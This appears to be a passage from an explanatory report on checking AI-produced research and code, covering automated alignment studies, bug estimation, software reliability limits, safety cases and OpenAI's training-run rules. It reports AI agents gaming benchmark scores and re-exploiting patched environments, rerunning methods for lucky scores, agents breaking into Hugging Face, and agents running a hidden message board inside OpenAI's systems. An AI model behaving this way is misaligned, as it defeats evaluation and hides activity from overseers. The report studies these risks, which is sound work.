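In one case Kosmos reached the same result as human researchers. They had found that cooling changes how mouse brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but had not yet published this when Kosmos received their data. Nine of the 15 substances that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the researchers' top 15, and the estimated changes were almost identical. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos replicated the finding, but in this report's terms it was a robustness check, because both analyses used the same 17 mice. If those mice were unusual, both results would be wrong. Kosmos also claimed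 to have ruled out another explanation, although the data recorded only the amount of each substance, not how fast the brain was making it.

Agents can also do simpler checks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that scores agents on whether they can reproduce published computational studies from the original code and data. This task suits AI because the agent's result can be checked against the published number. But a match shows only that the files produce that number, and an agent that knows the number in advance could keep adjusting its settings until its result matches.

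Kirgis and colleagues studied a harder task. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

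The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent data. Both papers would probably have passed a reproduction.

Their main faults were in the reasoning. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. It tried six measures based on the model's internals, none of which helped, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent studied personality traits in language models, using a handful that its reviewer thought it had picked by hand.

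Negative conclusions are especially weak when they come from small experiments. If an idea has an even chance of working and the experiment has only 20% power, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea works from 50% to about 46%. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests that Kirgis and colleagues considered too small. AI reviewers later pointed out many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

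Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their approach. To check robustness, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures.

Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. The best-of-20 problem also applies here, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

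### Automated research on AI safety

Companies now use AI agents for some alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. A false finding in this research could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach with perfect training data. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% closes half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents closed 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

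The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could gradually fit their methods to the test. They also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and found new ways when the researchers patched the environment. The 97% is therefore weaker evidence than the attempts to use the methods elsewhere. The best method worked on new sets of mathematics and coding problems. The second-best closed 75% of the gap in mathematics but lowered performance on code, according to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which they were found.

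In a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built in more of these checks from the start. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each one, the agents tried to improve a small model's score on three to five public benchmarks. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any result and could not change the description later, which prevented it from inventing a reason for a lucky score.

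For all ten behaviours, the method that scored highest on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The researchers then tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. The methods also helped in almost every case in an *audit*, where another AI system invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. These tests come much closer to replication than rerunning the original benchmarks would, although the audits used a Claude model to write the questions and grade the answers.

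The size of the improvement is less certain because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, each winning score is the best of about 150 noisy ones. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would overstate its method's performance by roughly 8 points. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents tried, the researchers flagged 39 as cheating, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

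The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. But the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, and the scoring was harsh on first attempts, since a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall. The comparison therefore shows that trying 150 methods with feedback beats proposing a few without it, but not that the agents have better ideas.

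A separate check was meant to detect any damage the methods did to the models' other abilities. It could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it didn't rule out smaller losses. Every method passed, although the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

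### When human judgement is the only check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they can't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An important example is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a much more capable model that could do serious harm.

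Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so it removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can read, which would reveal what the test is for.

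Even correctly run studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose ten experiments all find a model honest, and all assume that it can't tell when it is being tested. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, an eleventh experiment of the same kind does not reduce that chance. People who treated the experiments as independent would become far too confident that the model is honest.

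In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology (they cite the Open Science Collaboration). For powerful AI systems, the correction might come too late, because the first clear sign of an error could be harm from a model that has already been released.

Chen and colleagues reply that their task avoids this danger because it tests methods against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues show that agents can improve scores on a measure people have already chosen, while Bowkis and colleagues ask whether the measure is a good guide to how a model will behave once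 it has real power.

The cases differ in whether anything besides a reviewer's opinion can reveal a mistake before it causes harm. If a graphics program only appears to be fast, someone who uses it will eventually notice. A method that reduces flattery on one benchmark may fail on another, and that failure harms nobody. But no safe experiment can show directly how a model would behave if it could do serious damage, so replication can only confirm results about substitutes for that situation. The benchmarks in the Anthropic study are such substitutes, and people had to judge that they were suitable. Some of the benchmarks also relied on a language model's grades, so calling them "objective" is an overstatement.

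### Research code has no fixed specification

Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among the crisp tasks, although they admit that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls. Those calls can determine the result. Unlike a competition problem, a research question usually doesn't come with a statement of what the program must do, because researchers often discover what they are asking by writing the code.

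In the thermostat study, the agent is told to compare gas bills. While writing the script, it finds that some families moved house halfway through the winter. It can follow the family, which measures whether people change their habits, or the house, which measures whether the device saves gas whoever lives there. Nobody had thought about this, so the original question didn't specify which. A human researcher might stop and ask a colleague. If an agent picks one silently, every test of the script can pass and a reproduction will give the same number, but the paper may answer a different question from the one its readers have in mind.

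Luo and colleagues found that an AI system's choice of which measure to report can be arbitrary. They gave Agent Laboratory two equally good ways to measure accuracy. When the instructions listed one first, in all 20 runs the system reported only that one, but when they listed the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs.

Writing down the method in advance, as the agents in Anthropic's study had to, prevents some undisclosed changes to it. This works best when people have already agreed on what counts as success. In open-ended research, the plan often has to change once the data arrive. But one of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five, before it could have learned much about the question.

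People look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. If researchers judge the code by its results and fix whatever goes wrong, as is often suggested, the bugs they miss will tend to favor their method. Suppose a project contains 100 bugs, half of which make the method look better than it is and half worse. If the team finds 80% of the bugs that make it look worse and 20% of those that make it look better, 50 bugs remain, and 40 of them favor the method. More rounds of correction at the same rates would increase that share.

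Reading the code can reveal these choices if the reader knows the subject well enough to recognise a choice that looks like a routine step. A replication can also reveal them if the second team starts from the research question and writes its own script. That team must also decide how to handle the families who moved. If it follows the house, whereas the agent followed the family, the two estimates of savings may differ enough for someone to ask why.

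## How much risk remains after every check has passed?

Work that has passed every check can still be defective. The chance of this depends on how much of the work was defective before checking, how much of the defective work the checks catch, and how much sound work they reject.

Suppose AI agents submit 100,000 changes to a codebase. One in five is defective, and the checks catch 95% of the defective ones without rejecting any sound ones. Of the 20,000 defective changes, 1,000 pass, along with all 80,000 sound ones. The defective share of what passed is

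1,000 / 81,000 ≈ 1.2%.

More generally, if d is the share of defective work at the start and c is the catch rate, the share after checking is

d(1 − c) / (d(1 − c) + 1 − d).

The agents will presumably redo the 19,000 rejected changes. If each new attempt has a 20% chance of being defective, and the agents keep trying until every change passes, all 100,000 changes will enter the codebase and about 1,200 of them will be defective. The real number could be higher, because an agent that sees why its change failed may learn to satisfy the check without removing the defect.

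A team that merges 1,000 changes a month at this rate adds 12 defects. If AI tools raise its output to 10,000 changes of the same quality, it adds 123. To get back to 12, the team would have to raise its catch rate from 95% to 99.5%. Halving the original defect rate cuts the final share of defective changes roughly in half, and so does halving the fraction of defects that the checks miss.

The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to know. The team can count the 19,000 changes it rejected, but it would have rejected the same number if 38,000 changes were defective and the checks caught only half of them. The team's records would be the same in both cases, with 81,000 changes passing, but 1.2% of those changes would be defective in the first case and 23% in the second.

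The share of bugs a check catches can be estimated by planting faults in the code, but the estimate may be too high because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Testing the check on bugs that caused past incidents tends to give too low an estimate, since earlier checks had already missed those bugs. Claude's review caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it probably catches more than a third of ordinary bugs.

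### Estimating the bugs that nobody found

Comparing what two reviewers found gives some idea of what both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs in a program and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 bugs on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs. If the second reviewer finds half of all bugs, the 15 must be half of the total, so the program has

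20 × 15 / 10 = 30

bugs. The two lists contain 25 different bugs between them, which leaves about 5 that neither reviewer found.

The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It would fall to about 1 unseen bug if the lists had shared 13 bugs instead of 10, and rise to about 15 if they had shared 7.

The calculation also assumes that a bug found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other bug to be found by the second. This is usually false because some bugs are harder to find than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs that fail together. Suppose the program also has 20 timing errors that neither reviewer knows how to look for. The reviewers' lists don't change, so the estimate of remaining bugs is still 5, but 25 remain. Two copies of an AI reviewer that always find the same 20 bugs would give an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, which implies that no bugs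 are left, however many both copies miss.

The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look in different places. If one reads the parser and the other reads the encryption code, they may find only one bug in common, and the formula gives a total of 300. But when two similar reviewers have read the same code, their estimate is more likely to be too low, so it gives them good reason to keep looking when it is high but not to stop when it is low.

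### One failure in a billion hours

Some software must be so reliable that counting its failures is impractical. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the usual requirement for critical systems on airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A limit this strict is reasonable, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

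By the 3/n limit, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 342 years with 1,000 copies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

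Engineers can try to shorten the testing by finding bugs, fixing them, and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

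Testing finds the frequent bugs first, so the remaining bugs are rarer and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that ran 3.7 times as long between failures after its total testing time was multiplied by nearly 12. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. On a million computers, such a fault would cause about 200 errors a year.

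A repair can increase the remaining risk by introducing a new fault of any size. If the count of failure-free hours restarts after every change, code that AI agents revise many times a day has little time to accumulate them.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by asking what someone with no prior knowledge should conclude. After t₀ hours without a failure, they put the chance of surviving another t hours at

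t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion hours.

The limit has exceptions, because the testing needed depends on the number of uses, and some systems are rarely used but quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to about 16 months. An emergency cut-out for a boiler might be such a system, but a flight control system isn't, and they consider slow systems outside their subject. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow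 a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Starting from more than test results

*Conservative Bayesian* methods let an assessor who has both a proof and test results use that evidence while assuming the worst about whatever it leaves open.

Suppose an assessor has studied a program's proof and is 90% sure that the program has no defects at all. For the other 10%, the assessor doesn't know how often the program would fail. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even if we knew a proof was wrong, the program's failure rate could still be anything from very low to very high. The program then passes 3,000 realistic tests. If θ is the 90% and p is the failure rate of a defective version, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the next use will fail:

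(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ), with n = 3,000.

The assessor doesn't know p, so the method assumes the value that makes failure on the next use most likely. If p were large, the program would almost certainly have failed a test already, and if p were tiny, it would hardly ever fail in future. The worst value lies in between, at about one in 3,000, and makes the chance of failure on the next use about one in 76,000. An assessor who started from ignorance would estimate that chance at about one in 3,000, so the proof lowers the estimate by a factor of about 25.

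Over long periods the difference is much greater. The chance of surviving a billion hours after 1,000 hours of testing was one in a million, but if there is a 90% chance that the program has no defects, there is at least a 90% chance that it never fails. Testing can hardly raise this figure, because a defect that causes a failure once in a million hours would probably go undetected in 1,000 hours of tests and then cause many failures during the billion.

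The result therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes a system's actual chance of failure, which is usually unknown, from the chance an assessor calculates from the evidence. Reading a proof can change only the second. The method also needs the same assumptions about the tests as the 3/n limit, and the assessor must not have already used those tests to arrive at the 90%. If the system has a single genuine failure, the chance that it is perfect falls to zero.

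Past results can constrain estimates of the remaining risk. In Vempaty and colleagues' experiments, 11.48% of one set of fully verified programs failed hidden tests, so nobody should have been more than about 88.5% sure that a typical program in that set was correct. But a past failure rate is useful only if the next program resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two software projects are.

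Even if new tasks are exactly like past ones, a good record proves less than people might expect. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a method's reliability and sees it succeed n times out of n should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. A team that switches to a new AI model every few months may never see ten successes from the same model.

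Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any. CompCert's verified stages, where years of random testing found no mistranslation, are now a plausible candidate. The rest of their argument still holds. They expected that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test would give more confidence than either alone, but not enough to establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

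### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Authorities nevertheless approve systems whose reliability nobody has measured. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly. According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. Without a measurement, people have to argue from several kinds of evidence, and many industries require them to write the argument down.

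An *assurance case* is such an argument. When it is about safety, engineers usually call it a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the boiler's cut-out might begin with the claim that the water never exceeds 90 degrees, and support it with four others:

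- The code switches the boiler off whenever the sensor reads above 85 degrees. (Evidence: a proof.)
- The sensor is accurate to within half a degree and takes a reading every minute. (Evidence: calibration.)
- The switch works. (Evidence: 3,000 tests.)
- The water never warms by more than 2 degrees a minute, and stops warming within a minute of the boiler going off. (Evidence: measurements.)

If all four are true, the water can be at 85.5 degrees without triggering the cut-out, reach 87.5 by the next reading, and warm by another 2 degrees before it stops, peaking at 89.5. That leaves only a small margin. With a cheaper sensor, accurate to within 2 degrees, the water could reach 91, even though the proof about the code would still be correct.

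A safety case also shows where doubts accumulate. Littlewood and Rushby advise adding the doubts about each claim, so an engineer who is 99% sure of each of the four claims can be at least 96% sure of all four. A much longer case can leave considerable doubt even if every part looks solid.

The main weakness is that the people who write the case usually want the system approved and can address only the dangers they have thought of. The Foretellix CTO Blog, whose author spent decades verifying chips and self-driving vehicles, recommends keeping a map of the situations a system might meet. For a vehicle, the map might combine 8 manoeuvres, 5 levels of traffic and 6 kinds of weather, which makes 240 combinations. If the engineers have tested 200, the other 40 stay on the map as known risks. When the vehicle fails in a new way, the engineers add a new dimension to the map as well as another test,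 but the map still can't include dimensions that nobody has thought of.

The blog also suggests that the method suits models that are already mostly well behaved. A model trying to evade its tests is more like an attacker and could look for the combinations that the map leaves out.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. OpenAI took up the idea for training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

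### OpenAI's plan for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents to start or continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

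The documents would have to address how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the review process. A second employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, all affected runs must pause.

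The dissenting report is a sensible way to counter the bias of people who want their own system approved, but it works only if the dissenter can annoy the training team without suffering for it. All the vetoes also belong to senior people at a company that benefits from training the model.

Under another rule, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time. This keeps a run from continuing while engineers sleep, as one with a reversed reward did at OpenAI in 2019. But the alert system is supposed to have high *recall*, meaning that it misses little, and such systems usually raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a million agent actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and about 10 real ones. Someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may well dismiss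 the next alert even if it is real, and the run will then continue.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't apply to deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. It also reported that OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

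By December, OpenAI wanted other laboratories to follow similar rules. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their scores. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Readers of a safety case built on such scores would have to trust the company's own measurement of its model's capability. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

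### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed giving AI systems safety guarantees with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

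The boiler shows how this differs from ordinary program verification. A proof about the cut-out's code covers only what the code does with a sensor reading. Adding the rule that the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute lets the proof establish that the water stays at or below 89.5 degrees, as long as the sensor, the switch and the water behave as modeled.

Andrew Dickson objected later that year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that this can't work for most of the harms people worry about. Proofs are about symbols, and a guarantee about the world needs a model of the world accurate enough to trust. Engineers can write such a model for a boiler. To prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless, they would have to predict its effects inside a human body from data that nobody has. Social harm is even harder to model. Nobody can write a formula for whether a chatbot's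 advice will ruin a marriage, or even agree on when the advice is to blame.

Supporters of the approach reply that a world model can be inaccurate as long as its errors are on the safe side. The boiler proof, for example, needs only an upper limit on how fast the water warms. They add that a guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty, and that the approach could first be used where good models already exist, such as in electricity grids, with a simple backup that takes over whenever measurements fall outside what the model allows.

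The replies are convincing for those areas, but they do more to narrow the original goal than to answer Dickson. A cautious limit is still a claim about the world that can be false. If the pump fails and the water starts warming by 6 degrees a minute, it can reach 97.5 degrees while the certificate remains valid. A backup that detects the fast warming helps only if it can act in time. For a chatbot's advice, no one has suggested a limit that is cautious enough to be safe but still lets the chatbot say anything useful.

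Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up to develop the idea. It has supported work on the mathematics and modelling languages that such world models would need. Progress since 2024 has been fastest on the verifier, and has come largely from general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5.5's proofs of the VeriContest theorems are an example, but the model received the specifications ready-made, and none of them covered the physical world.

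### After release

Since some defects will pass every check, developers also try to limit the damage. In a *staged release*, a new version goes to a few users first. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and a new version contains a defect that affects one request in 100,000. If everyone gets the new version at once, about 100 requests fail each day. If 1% of users get it, about one request fails each day, and the chance of at least one failure within three days is 95%. If the developers notice the defect and stop the release after three days, about three requests will have failed instead of 300.

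A staged release works for defects that are fairly common and easy to notice. A defect that affects one request in 10 million would take about 300 days to appear with the same probability. A thermostat that fails below ten degrees will pass a staged release in July. An attacker who finds a flaw during the first stage can wait to exploit it until everyone has the new version. Many wrong answers cause no visible failure, as when an AI-written script silently drops homes from a study.

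When monitoring reveals a fault, developers can restore the previous version of the code (a *rollback*), but this can't undo harm already done, such as the theft of private keys through Heartbleed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies other people have made.

Repairing released software is often better than rolling it back, but a repair takes longer, and users have to install it. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI has made relying on such repairs a losing strategy. Mozilla used AI models to help fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and attackers can use similar models to look for the bugs that remain. Galois, which works on formal verification, recommends proving critical components correct before release, and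 suggests that such a proof could make later patches unnecessary.

The company is right about the imbalance, but its promise is too strong, because code outside the proof can still need repairs, as lean-zip's archive reader did. Finding 423 bugs before attackers do also helps, but how much it helps depends on how many bugs remain, which is the question Aitel and Geer raise.

Developers can roll back an AI model during training too, by returning to a copy saved before a problem began. The Foretellix CTO Blog recommends doing this, then fixing the problem and testing again, but developers have to know when the problem began. According to the blog, OpenAI's agents had been running a hidden message board in one of the company's internal systems since early May 2026. OpenAI deleted the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents built another within days. Anyone looking for a clean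 copy of the model that summer could easily have picked one from June, when the board was already running.
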